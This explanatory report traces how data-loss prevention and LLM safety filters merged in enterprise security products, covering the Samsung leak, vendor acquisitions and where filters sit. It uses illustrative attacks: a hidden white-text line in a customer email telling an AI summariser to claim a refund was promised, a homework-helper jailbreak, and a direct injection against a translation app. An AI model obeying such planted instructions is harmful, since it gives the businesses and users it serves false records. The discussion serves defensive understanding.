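# LLM Safety Filters in Enterprise Data-Loss Prevention and Security Products

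## What did data-loss prevention and LLM safety filters each do before they were combined?

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software recognises sensitive data and stops or records its movement to places where policy forbids it. An LLM safety filter inspects the text going into or out of a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and acts on it, for instance by blocking it or masking part of it. Vendors often call such a filter a guardrail. The filter's detector scores the text, and can be a simple pattern rule, a trained classifier or a second language model.

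Companies that sell firewalls, web gateways and DLP now also sell LLM filters, in several cases after buying a start-up that made one. But DLP and LLM filters developed separately. DLP comes from corporate security and deals with leaks of an organisation's own data. LLM filters come from online comment moderation and, a little later, from research on ways to trick language models. They deal with text that is harmful in itself or that makes a model misbehave.

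Data-loss prevention and LLM safety filters each have tools for different parts of the same email. For example, an employee of an online furniture shop might ask an AI assistant to summarise a customer's complaint. The customer writes that her wardrobe arrived broken and that the shop charged her twice, and she gives her card number and home address so that someone can put it right. She adds that the delivery driver was a useless idiot and that she could have strangled him. Below her signature, in white text on a white background, is an instruction for any AI assistant summarising the message to state that the shop has already promised a full refund.

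### Data leaving the organisation

For a long time, corporate security mostly meant keeping outsiders out with firewalls, virus scanners and similar tools. Haller (2014), in *When Data Is a Risk*, compares this approach to a medieval town wall. It is not much use against insiders, and Haller gives the example of Edward Snowden, who collected large amounts of sensitive data inside a highly secured organisation and got it out. The organisation learned about it from the press.

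DLP predates the Snowden case. *Data Loss Prevention* (Wlosinski, 2018) dates it to around 2007, when existing defences were clearly not stopping data breaches reliably and the security industry set out to protect the data itself. DLP therefore examines the content being moved as well as who is connecting to what. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines its purpose as stopping sensitive data from leaving a security boundary.

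Definitions of sensitive data are partly standard and partly up to the organisation. Microsoft, whose Purview suite includes a widely sold DLP product, lists card numbers, health records, Social Security numbers, financial data and proprietary data. An administrator writes a policy that states what to look for, where to look and what to do on a match. A policy can also act on a sensitivity label, a mark such as "Confidential" on a file or message. Many rules consider both the type of data and its destination, because a card number sent between two colleagues in the accounts department may be routine, but sending it to a private mailbox is a leak. One of Microsoft's sample conditions is an email containing 95 Social Security numbers and addressed to someone outside the organisation.

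Traditionally, DLP products have inspected data in four places:

- On the endpoint, meaning the employee's laptop or desktop, where the software can stop someone from copying a file to a USB stick.
- In email, as a message passes through the mail system. Microsoft's product checks new messages and leaves alone those already lying in a mailbox.
- At a web proxy, a server that relays the staff's web traffic and can inspect uploads.
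- In cloud storage, where the software scans files at rest and can restrict who may open them.

Data has to be guarded in many places because company networks no longer have a single perimeter. NIST's *Guide to a Secure Enterprise Network Landscape* (2022), from the US standards agency, describes this change, with staff connecting from home and hotels and company data held by several cloud providers. One response was the cloud access security broker, software that sits between an organisation and its cloud services. The first versions showed which cloud applications employees were using without permission, a practice known as shadow IT. Later versions added DLP for the data flowing in and out.

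Newcomers easily confuse three common neighbouring products with DLP. A secure web gateway filters the web traffic of an organisation's staff to keep them away from malicious sites and enforce company policy. Cloudflare's *What is a secure web gateway (SWG)?* says it also prevents data leakage, so it overlaps with DLP. A web application firewall protects an organisation's own website from incoming attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a web form. OWASP's *Web Application Firewall* says that proxies generally protect clients, while web application firewalls protect servers. NIST's *Endpoint Protection Platform* defines endpoint protection as software that guards laptops and workstations against attack. Antivirus is the familiar example.

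When a DLP rule matches, the response can be mild. Microsoft describes a pop-up warning, a block that the user may override by typing a justification, a block without an override, and quarantine for stored files. The override makes sense mainly for honest employees in a hurry, since having to type a justification would hardly deter a spy. Purview logs the monitored activity by default. Microsoft also advises administrators to run a new policy in simulation mode first, which records matches without blocking anything, to see how much legitimate work the policy would interrupt.

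In the furniture shop, a DLP rule would match the card number and perhaps the address. The customer was free to send them, so receiving them is not a leak. The rule becomes relevant when the employee passes the email to the assistant. Policy may well allow this if the shop runs the assistant itself or has a suitable contract with the provider, but pasting the email into a public chatbot would be a violation. A DLP rule for personal data would not match the insult or the hidden line, wherever they were sent.

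### The Samsung leak

In early April 2023, DLP teams had an early warning about chatbots when Korean media reported that several Samsung Electronics employees had uploaded sensitive data to ChatGPT. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, describes two of the cases. One employee reportedly sent confidential source code when asking for help with a faulty database. Another shared an entire meeting so that the chatbot could write the minutes.

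On 1 May 2023, Samsung told staff at one of its biggest divisions that it was banning tools like ChatGPT. According to an internal memo seen by Bloomberg and reported in The Japan Times (2023), the company was concerned that the data ended up on external servers, was hard to retrieve or delete, and might eventually be seen by other users. The last concern had some basis, because OpenAI could then use what people typed into ChatGPT to train its models, and it asked them not to share sensitive information. Samsung soon clarified that the ban was temporary. Amazon had warned its staff in January, and Apple restricted the use of ChatGPT in May, according to *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (Gordon, 2023).

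The two Samsung employees were doing their jobs, not stealing data, but the tool they used ran on another company's computers. For DLP this was a familiar kind of accident, because a prompt is an upload. Existing products could be extended to cover prompts fairly directly, at least for data with a recognisable form. Microsoft now gives the example of a user who tries to paste card numbers into ChatGPT and is either blocked or shown a warning they can override.

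Samsung's source code and meeting notes did not follow a fixed format as card numbers do, and a rule that depends on sensitivity labels works only if somebody has applied the label. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes a payments company's system for routing its model traffic, notes that matching patterns is not enough even for numbers and dates, because the surrounding words decide whether they are sensitive. It presents DLP on prompts as a way to reduce exposure, without guaranteeing that every sensitive value stays inside the company.

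Leaks like Samsung's are still common. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people in critical infrastructure. The AI incidents they reported most often were uploads of their organisation's material to public tools. One organisation had found "a huge volume of documents being uploaded into ChatGPT" in its logs. Participants mostly credited monitoring and DLP with discovering the incidents, which they described as limited and without malicious intent. This is decent evidence that DLP catches some of these uploads, but we can't tell what share it catches, since people cannot report incidents that nobody noticed. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) includes the much-quoted figure that 34.8% of the data employees submit to AI tools is sensitive. That figure comes from Cyberhaven, which sells DLP, and depends on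 the company's own classification of what is sensitive.

### Harmful content

LLM safety filters began as tools for moderating website comments. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google unit, released Perspective, a classifier for toxic comments that anyone could use. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new texts into categories, usually by scoring each one. The New York Times announced that Perspective would let it open comments on most of its articles by the end of that year. By 2021 Jigsaw was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop, a technology and security news site.

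Makers of language models had a similar problem, except that the abusive text came from their own software. Jigsaw's engineering manager Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used Perspective to measure the toxicity of what their models wrote and to remove harmful material from training data (*How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. Its last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

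Classifiers made for conversations with language models followed, including Meta's Llama Guard in 2023 and WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma in 2024. They can check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, typically for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and similar categories. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026), a paper from Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, contrasts these categories with the credentials, personal data and confidential business information that enterprise DLP covers. Developers fix a safety classifier's categories during training, so a company that wants to add "unreleased product roadmaps" needs labelled examples and people who know how to train the model further.

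Older classifiers could use one general list of harms for every company because a threat of violence is a threat in any company's chat window. They had no category for confidential business information because something like a product roadmap is sensitive only to the company that owns it, and only until the launch. The destination also matters less in moderation, which is concerned with what a text expresses, than in DLP, which has to determine whether a particular recipient may have it.

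In the customer's email, a moderation classifier might give a high score to the sentence about strangling the driver, though most people would read it as exasperation. The card number and the politely worded hidden line fit none of the harm categories above.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Language models follow instructions in text, so people have a reason to write text that steers them. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce something forbidden by its safety training or by its operator, the organisation that deploys the model in a product. For example, a school might run a homework helper that must never give finished answers. A pupil could jailbreak it by getting it to play the teacher's answer key and read out the answer to question four. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the restrictions that the operator or developer placed on the model.

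Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It is direct when the attacker types it in. For example, the operator of a translation app might instruct the model to translate everything into French. A user then tells it to stop translating and write a limerick about a cat, and the model complies. The limerick is harmless, but the operator has lost control of its application. Direct injection and jailbreaking overlap a good deal because the user works against the operator in both, and a single prompt can be both.

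Indirect prompt injection differs in that the user is innocent. The attacker's text is in a document, an email, a web page or tool output that the user's assistant reads while working. Tool output is the data a tool returns to an agent, a system in which a model calls tools such as email or a database to carry out a task. The line about the refund in the customer's email is an indirect injection. The employee made a harmless request for a summary. Whoever wrote the line is the attacker, and the employee and the shop are the victims because they may end up with a false record of a promise. The model receives the request and the email together as text, and it may treat a sentence in the email as an instruction.

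The literature on these attacks is about as old as ChatGPT. For prompt injection, Park and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro and a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues. Existing security products did little to stop these attacks. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) explains why a web application firewall misses both kinds. Such a firewall checks the structure of web requests and looks for known signatures of malicious code. A jailbreak arrives in a well-formed request from an ordinary address and contains no code, because the attack lies in the meaning of the words. The firewall also evaluates each request separately, so it can miss jailbreaks that build up over several turns of conversation, each of which looks harmless.

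The paper's writers work for NeuralTrust, a security vendor, and later propose a new software layer for the purpose, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their diagnosis still seems right. The refund line is an ordinary English sentence, and a detector has to recognise that it is addressed to the assistant and meant to direct the summary. A DLP rule for card numbers would not help either. The two concerns overlap when someone injects an instruction for an agent to send data somewhere. If the hidden line had been an instruction to forward the shop's customer list, an injection detector might have caught it on the way in, and a DLP rule might have caught the list on the way out.

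### Misses and false alarms

All these detectors sometimes miss attacks, or leaks in the case of DLP, and sometimes flag harmless text. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks or leaks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

Park and colleagues tested PolicyGuard, a system in which a language model reads a company's written DLP policy and decides whether a prompt may go to a coding assistant. They used 927 prompts. Of the 368 that should have been stopped, the system stopped 355 and missed 13, a true-positive rate of 96.5%. They call this the effective block rate, and count a prompt as stopped if the system holds it for review. The other 559 prompts were harmless, and the system wrongly blocked 17 of them, a false-positive rate of 3.0%.

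The true-positive and false-positive rates need to be read together, because a detector that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100% but is unusable. The share of harmless traffic also matters. About two in five of the test prompts were sensitive, which is probably far more than in ordinary office work. If a company's staff send 10,000 harmless prompts a day, a false-positive rate of 3% means 300 interruptions a day.

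Many detectors produce a score and flag a text if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a moderation classifier gives the sentence about strangling the driver 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter flags it if the threshold is 0.6. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lets the sentence through, but also lets through a genuine threat that scored 0.75. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, and only a better detector can reduce both.

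The right detection threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so DLP and safety filters had reason to set it differently. Park and colleagues argue that a missed leak exposes data irreversibly while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer, so PolicyGuard blocks a prompt whenever its classifier fails to answer within ten seconds. A website that misses an abusive comment can still delete it an hour later. An administrator may now have to weigh these harms for both kinds of detection in one product suite. Microsoft's Purview, for example, has DLP rules for card numbers, a compliance tool that checks prompts and responses for harassment, threats and adult content, and a policy template for risky AI use that includes prompt injection.

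## Why did security vendors take over LLM filtering?

Many security vendors got their LLM filters by buying start-ups. Of the main buyers, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point are best known for firewalls, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne for endpoint protection, and Zscaler for its secure web gateway. Cisco makes network equipment, F5 sells systems that deliver and protect web applications, and Cato Networks sells networking and security together as a cloud service.

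Cisco was an early buyer, completing its purchase of Robust Intelligence on 24 September 2024, according to Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024). Robust Intelligence made a firewall for AI applications that checked everything going into and out of a model. Cisco's investment arm had already been investing in the company for two years, and some of Cisco's customers had stalled their generative AI projects over security worries, according to CX Today's *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup*. The rush of similar purchases came a year later, when five vendors announced or completed one in September 2025 alone.

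The table lists the price in early reports and, where one exists, the buyer's own published figure. Most of the early prices are in *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on technology.

| Buyer | Start-up | Date | Early reported price | Buyer's own figure | What the start-up made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Completed September 2024 | About $500M (estimate) | None | Firewall for model inputs and outputs |
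| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Completed July 2025 | $650M | $634.5M | Security for AI models and applications, including the open-source filter LLM Guard |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Completed September 2025 | $250–300M | About $180M | Protection for employees' use of AI tools |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | Announced September 2025 | $300–350M | None | Controls on a company's use of AI |
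| CrowdStrike | Pangea | Completed September 2025 | $260M | About $223M, net of cash acquired | Prompt filter and monitoring of AI use |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | Completed September 2025 | $180M | $180M | Filter and attack testing |
| Check Point | Lakera | Completed late 2025 | About $300M | About $190M, net of cash acquired | Filter (Lakera Guard) and attack testing (Lakera Red) |
| Zscaler | SPLX | Announced November 2025 | Not disclosed | None | Automated attack testing |
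| Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | Completed May 2026 | Not disclosed | None | AI gateway |

The acquisition prices disclosed by buyers are mostly lower than those in early reports. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) gave a price of $250 million to $300 million, citing the newspaper Globes, but SentinelOne's *Form 8-K* (2025) gives about $180 million. Check Point paid about $190 million for Lakera, over a third less than Forrester's figure. Accounting may explain part of the gap. CrowdStrike's annual report gives a price for Pangea that excludes the stock awards staff earn by staying on. Palo Alto Networks (2025) also excluded most of the $106.5 million in awards it issued when it bought Protect AI from that deal's price.

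Forrester lists eight deals, leaving out SPLX and Portkey but including Tenable's purchase of Apex Security for about $105 million. Using the buyers' own figures where they exist, the eight total roughly $2.3 billion. That is small for the industry, where Palo Alto Networks alone agreed to pay about $25 billion for the identity security company CyberArk. AI deals were also a small part of the year's dealmaking. The trade publication SecurityWeek tracked 426 security mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, according to Kovacs (2026).

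More deals followed in 2026, and some of the buyers were not security vendors. OpenAI announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes tools that attack a model to find its weaknesses. Anaconda, which makes software for data scientists, bought the AI security company Enkrypt AI in August (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). In November CrowdStrike said it would buy two more start-ups, Fiddler and Dreadnode, for a reported $495 million. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, attributes about four-fifths of that to Fiddler. Fiddler tests agents before launch and filters their prompts and outputs afterwards, while Dreadnode runs simulated attacks on them.

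### What the vendors were buying

The buyers' financial accounts suggest that the filters were a minor part of what they paid for. CrowdStrike valued Pangea's technology at $13.2 million, about 6% of the purchase price. It booked most of the rest as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to Pangea's staff, growth in new markets and the benefits of combining the two businesses. Palo Alto Networks valued Protect AI's technology at $70 million, or 11% of the price. These percentages are weak evidence, because both companies also booked most of the price as goodwill when they bought start-ups unrelated to LLM filters. But they fit Forrester's explanation that the vendors wanted talent, a shorter route to market and, above all, to avoid being the only major vendor with nothing to offer in AI security. That last motive would have existed however well the filters worked.

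Security vendors have an advantage over start-ups in filtering because their software already runs on the laptops, web proxies and cloud services that prompts pass through. When Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, it told SecurityWeek that it would add the start-up's technology to its existing security and networking products, which would give it "unparalleled visibility into all of a customer’s AI traffic".

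Suppose the furniture shop already runs a web proxy that checks uploads for card numbers. If the proxy's maker adds a detector for prompt injection, the shop pays for a licence and changes a setting. Buying a detector from a start-up would mean signing a new contract, reviewing the start-up's security, and installing new software or rerouting traffic. The start-up's detector would have to be much better to justify the extra work.

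By then, DLP and LLM filtering had become so close that an administrator could set up both in Pangea's product. The product gathered data on employees' AI use through a browser extension and an AI gateway, a proxy through which an organisation routes its model traffic to apply identity, policy, filtering and logging in one place. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025), the gateway removed sensitive business information from prompts, which is DLP, and scanned the answers for malicious content, which is LLM filtering.

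The vendors also had customers and salespeople. In August 2025 Palo Alto Networks had about 75,000 customers, and a young company might need years to get a meeting with a fraction of them. Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said that month that buying Protect AI had helped start conversations with its customers about AI security (CRN, *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings*).

Start-ups had their own reasons to sell. Forrester mentions tight security budgets and protectionist rules, which make it hard for a small company to meet every country's requirements on where data and staff must be. The prices were also attractive. Pangea had raised about $27 million from investors and sold for roughly eight times that, while Lakera had raised about $31 million and sold for roughly six times that.

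Customers also wanted separate filters because they depended on other companies' models. A company that rents a model from OpenAI or Google can write instructions for it and can sometimes train it further on its own examples, but it cannot redo the model's safety training. It also cannot control when the provider replaces the model with a new version, which may respond differently to the same attack. The company can, however, change a filter that sits outside the model. F5 gave this as a reason for buying CalypsoAI, saying its customers wanted filters that "adapt as models change". According to Frontier Enterprise's *F5 wraps up US$180M acquisition of CalypsoAI*, F5 presents the product as model-agnostic, meaning the same filter works with any model.

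### The case for central filtering

The case for central filtering is clearest in a company with many AI systems. If the furniture shop grew, it might have a customer chatbot built on one provider's model, a coding assistant from another and an agent that handles refunds. Staff would also use public chatbots in their browsers. Each team could install its own filter, but some wouldn't get round to it, and the others would choose different detectors, thresholds and places to keep their logs. If the shop then decided that customers' home addresses must not reach any outside model, someone would have to find and change every system.

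When one filter covers all of a company's AI systems, the security team can change a rule once and have it apply to every system, even one whose developer has left. If a customer list leaks, investigators have a single log to search. The company can also give auditors one explanation of how it controls its use of AI, and it can replace a model without rebuilding the protections around it.

Palo Alto Networks (2026) made this argument when it completed its purchase of Portkey, calling the AI gateway the "central nervous system for all AI traffic". Besides inspecting text, its gateway is meant to check every agent's identity, send each request to a suitable model and control costs. Lee Klarich, the company's product and technology chief, argued that the vendor should do the integration for organisations, which would otherwise either scramble to integrate a patchwork of separate products or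 fall behind while waiting for older platforms to catch up.

Scale may help with detection too, because a vendor that inspects traffic for thousands of customers can learn from an attack on one and update the detector for all. Lakera had learned from attacks in a similar way through Gandalf, a public online game in which players try to persuade a chatbot to reveal a password. The game produced more than 80 million attack patterns, according to CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera*.

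The argument about rules and logs is convincing, and companies with no filter to sell have acted on it. The payments company in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, for example, routes its model traffic through a central system. But the argument is about administration. A detector does not get better at recognising injected instructions because its maker also sells the firewall, and a central filter's mistakes affect every system behind it. The argument also matters less to a company with a single chatbot, and it supports managing policy in one place more than it supports buying from a firewall vendor, since a company could build a central system from open-source parts.

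### Lock-in

A company that writes its rules, tunes its thresholds and keeps its logs in one vendor's product will find it hard to switch to another. The trade publication Converge Digest attributes F5's purchase partly to demand for AI security that is independent of the model providers. That independence benefits customers, but they then depend on F5. Forrester, which is generally positive about the purchases, advises security chiefs to ask their vendors which features are available now and whether AI security will be bundled or priced separately.

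Protect AI's LLM Guard shows what can happen to a product after a sale. Cankurt (2026), in *LLM Guard*, describes it as a free toolkit with 15 scanners for text going into a model and 20 for text coming out, which worked with any provider's model. Its last release came out in May 2025, two months before Palo Alto Networks completed the purchase. The maintainers archived the code on 9 July 2026, so anyone can still download it but nobody will fix it there. Ben (2026), in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, points out that companies still using it now have unmaintained security software on their AI traffic. Grepture, the vendor that published the post, presumably wants those companies as customers, but the point is correct.

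It is unclear how much the purchase contributed to this, since releases had stopped before it closed and many open-source projects fade without being bought. Because LLM Guard had an open licence, other developers could copy the code and continue developing it. PyPI's *llm guardrails maintained* offers one such copy, with promised security fixes. Customers of a closed filter cannot do the same if the vendor retires it.

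A company that relies on one vendor is also exposed to that vendor's failures. On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines and other organizations. CrowdStrike recorded about $118 million in related expenses in the year to January 2026, and Delta Air Lines was still suing it. The incident did not involve LLM filters, but a company that routes all its model traffic through one product has to consider what would happen if that product failed.

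### Fewer independent testers

Several of the acquired companies tested AI systems for weaknesses. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, Zscaler bought SPLX, and CrowdStrike is buying Dreadnode, while CalypsoAI and Lakera sold testing alongside their filters. Who owns the tester matters because customers use such tests to decide which model to rent and whether a filter is worth its price.

Promptfoo is the clearest case because its new owner, OpenAI, makes models. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI plans to build them into Frontier, its platform for running agents, and says it will continue the open-source version. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, argues in *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* that the built-in tools may be good enough for a customer that uses only OpenAI's models. A customer that uses several providers would want a tester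 with no reason to favour one of them.

Sacra also describes Protect AI, SPLX and Noma as alternatives to Promptfoo. Palo Alto Networks owns Protect AI, and Zscaler owns SPLX. Both testers may well be neutral between OpenAI and Google, but their owners sell filters, which gives the testers a reason to find problems that their owner's filter fixes and to test that filter less strictly. This doesn't prove that any of these companies has skewed a result, but customers will find it harder to tell whether one has. The open-source tools are useful partly because outsiders can run the same test themselves.

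Independent companies still exist, but they are now a minority among the makers of filters. HiddenLayer, for example, raised $100 million in September 2026 to expand its protection for AI systems in use (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026) listed 17 filters on 20 November. Security vendors had acquired five of them, and Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, had acquired a sixth, Guardrails AI. Another eight come from large technology and network companies such as Amazon, Meta and Cloudflare. The remaining three are Vigil, an open-source library whose code last changed in January 2024, and filters from two start-ups, Lasso Security and NeuralTrust. The list is incomplete and omits HiddenLayer.

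### The size of the business

Palo Alto Networks reported that Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform that includes Protect AI and Portkey, had more than 1,000 customers in November 2026, five quarters after its launch. The platform had nearly $170 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions). In *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth*, Alspach (2026) reports that Arora called it the fastest-growing product in the company's history.

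That works out to just under $170,000 per customer per year, so most of these buyers are not small firms trying out a filter. Only about one in seventy of the company's customers has bought the product. The revenue figure overstates the market for filtering alone, because Prisma AIRS also covers things like finding a company's AI systems and checking them for weaknesses before launch.

On the same day, Palo Alto Networks announced that it plans to buy Applied Compute for $4.5 billion in its own shares, about seven times the price of Protect AI. It expects to complete the deal by the end of April 2027. Applied Compute helps businesses train open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Its annualised revenue reached $100 million within 18 months of its founding.

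The purchase takes Palo Alto Networks well beyond filtering other companies' models. Arora wants to train a supervising model alongside each customer's application, partly because he doubts that an outsider can judge how someone else's application should behave. He also expects businesses to prefer models they can train on their own data and run where they like. Customers buy outside filters partly because they cannot change the model, and if Arora is right, that reason will apply to fewer systems. He also told analysts that he wants a share of the revenue from the use of AI models, and he thinks the new business could outgrow everything the company does today.

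### Filters from cloud and model providers

The companies that provide models are also adding security filters as security vendors move into LLM filtering. Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft sells Prompt Shields and Google sells Model Armor, each as part of its cloud services. All three check for prompt attacks, and the Amazon and Google products also check for sensitive data. For a developer who already runs an application in one of these clouds, the provider's filter has the advantage of already being there, as the web proxy was in the furniture shop.

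Amazon's filter can also check text for models outside its Bedrock service, and Google's works with any model, so an organisation could send all its traffic through either one. This weakens the security vendors' argument that a customer with several providers needs a filter that belongs to none of them. The vendors' main advantage over the cloud filters is their presence on laptops and in browsers, where staff use chatbots that the company never set up.

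AI laboratories are also buying security companies. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, and *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's deal for Opaque, whose technology uses hardware to protect sensitive data while an AI system works on it. Opaque addresses the worry that led Samsung to ban ChatGPT, about what happens to data once it is on someone else's computers, though it does not make a filter.

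Providers and vendors also cooperate. According to Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS* (2026), Palo Alto Networks described in October 2026 how Prisma AIRS inspects prompts in Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for businesses. The inspection runs through connection points called inference hooks. A customer can therefore use Anthropic's platform while keeping its rules and logs in Palo Alto's. But Anthropic controls the hooks, so Prisma AIRS can inspect only what Anthropic passes to it.

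## Where does the filter sit, and what happens to a prompt on its way through?

A filter's position determines which prompts it can check, whether it has any information about who wrote them, and whether it can stop an answer before the user reads it. Vendors offer filters in six main positions.

| Position | What passes through it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's device or browser | Text that the employee types or pastes | Microsoft's Global Secure Access client, together with a web gateway |
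| Web gateway | Employees' traffic to outside websites, including public chatbots | Cloudflare's AI prompt protection |
| Network edge | Outsiders' requests to the company's own applications | Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps |
| AI gateway | Traffic between the company's applications and the models they use | Cloudflare's AI Gateway |
| Application's own code | Whatever text the developer submits for checking | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails |
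| Assistant's platform | Prompts, and the files and emails that the assistant retrieves | Microsoft Purview DLP for Copilot |

A company may use several of these filters at once. If an employee of the furniture shop pastes the customer's complaint into ChatGPT, the text goes through the filters on the device and at the web gateway. If the customer types the same complaint into a chatbot on the shop's website, it goes through the filter at the network edge, then the one at the AI gateway when the chatbot sends it to a model.

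### Between employees and public chatbots

Browsers encrypt a prompt before sending it, so the simplest place to read it is on the employee's device. A DLP rule that stops someone from pasting a card number into ChatGPT can work there. But the company has to install software on every device, and it usually can't do that on employees' own phones.

A web gateway receives the prompt encrypted and has to decrypt it to check it. This is called TLS inspection, after the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The company sets up its devices to trust a certificate that the gateway uses. The gateway can then decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again before sending it to the website.

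Microsoft's filter against prompt injection uses a program on each Windows device to send the employee's web traffic to Microsoft's gateway, which decrypts and checks it. Administrators can use a certificate that Microsoft manages or supply their own, according to *Protect enterprise generative AI apps with prompt injection protection* (2026). They can also apply the filter to only some employees, because employees sign in with their work accounts.

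According to the limits Microsoft published during the preview, the filter checked text but not files, and it worked only with services that send prompts as JSON, a common data format, which ruled out Gemini. It also cut off prompts after 10,000 characters, roughly 1,700 words, so it may have missed an instruction at the end of a long document. The setup guide didn't state how much delay the filter added. To cover files, Microsoft has been adding Purview's DLP rules to the same gateway. Microsoft's *Integration with Entra GSA Internet Access to enable sensitive file filtering* gave September 2026 as the target for general availability.

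Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) describes a web gateway that reads both prompts and answers. The gateway first identifies the application, such as ChatGPT, and what the employee is doing, such as sending a prompt or sharing a conversation. It then extracts the prompt and passes it to the detectors. Chatbot websites use undocumented formats, so Cloudflare has to work out each one separately. At launch, the gateway covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity.

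Cloudflare's rules can depend on the employee's department, so a company might let its personnel department ask a chatbot for someone's personal details but stop engineers from doing the same. The filter is part of Cloudflare's DLP product, but it looks for jailbreaks and requests for malicious code as well as personal data, passwords and source code. Cloudflare expected the detectors to take up to about a second in most cases.

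### Around the company's own applications

A filter at the network edge protects public applications, such as the furniture shop's chatbot. Cloudflare offers one as an addition to its web application firewall. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) explains that the filter recognises the main model providers' request formats and scans the whole request if the format is unfamiliar. Scanning the whole request can cause false alarms. If the shop's website sends the customer's name in a separate field that never reaches the model, the filter may still flag it as personal data.

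The network edge filter has no information about job titles or departments, but it can use other facts about the visitor. For example, a suspicious prompt is more worrying if it comes from an internet address that was just used to probe the login page. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture* says the detectors run in parallel, so adding another one should not add much time, but Cloudflare gives no figure for the delay the filter adds.

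The network edge filter checks only part of a conversation. As of August 2026, Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* describes it as scanning incoming JSON requests. It would check what a customer types into the chatbot, but not the chatbot's answer or text the chatbot later fetches from the shop's records. A separate Cloudflare feature can log sensitive data in answers.

An AI gateway is better placed for this because it sits between the application and the model. Applications send their requests to it directly, so it needs no TLS inspection. According to Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, its AI gateway can check prompts, answers and any tool output that the application includes as text. The gateway does not decode images and attachments that the application has encoded as text. It shares its definitions of sensitive data with Cloudflare's web gateway, so the furniture shop could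 define the format of its customer numbers once and use the definition in both.

An AI gateway receives only the user information that the application passes on. If the shop's chatbot uses a single key for all its requests, the gateway cannot tell customers apart. Cloudflare's gateway also applies the same DLP policy to all its traffic, so a company that wants different rules for different applications has to set up separate gateways.

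A filter that the application calls from its own code can use more of the application's information, such as which text came from the customer, which instructions came from the company, and usually who has logged in. With Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, developers can choose which parts of the user's input to check, according to AWS's *Use your guardrail with inference operations to evaluate user input*. But every team has to add the call and keep it working.

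Vendrell Farreny and colleagues describe a compromise called a sidecar, a small proxy that runs next to each application. Teams keep some control over their filtering without writing it into the application.

### One request through PayPal's gateway

PayPal, the payments company behind *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, built its own AI gateway. By September 2026 more than 12,000 developers were using it, along with hundreds of business applications, to reach over 100 models. If the furniture shop had the same gateway and an employee asked the shop's assistant to summarise the complaint, the request would go through these steps:

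1. The assistant sends the request with an internal token that identifies the employee and the assistant. The gateway waits for the whole request to arrive, because the name of the chosen model is in the body, and then checks the token.
2. The gateway looks up the model and checks whether the employee may use it. The rules name senior managers and cover everyone who reports to them, directly or indirectly, so nobody has to rewrite them when a team moves. An employee who asks for a forbidden model gets the same reply as one who asks for a model that does not exist.
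3. If the company's policy for this assistant requires data inspection, pattern rules and a detection model look for personal and payment data in the complaint. Both run on the company's own systems.
4. The gateway fetches a credential for the model provider, which it never shows to the assistant. It also checks the employee's spending against any limits.
5. The gateway translates the request into the provider's format and sends it. An assistant written for Anthropic's format can therefore use an OpenAI model.
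6. The answer comes back in pieces. The gateway translates each piece into the assistant's format and passes it on. When the answer is complete, the gateway records how much text the model processed and what it cost.

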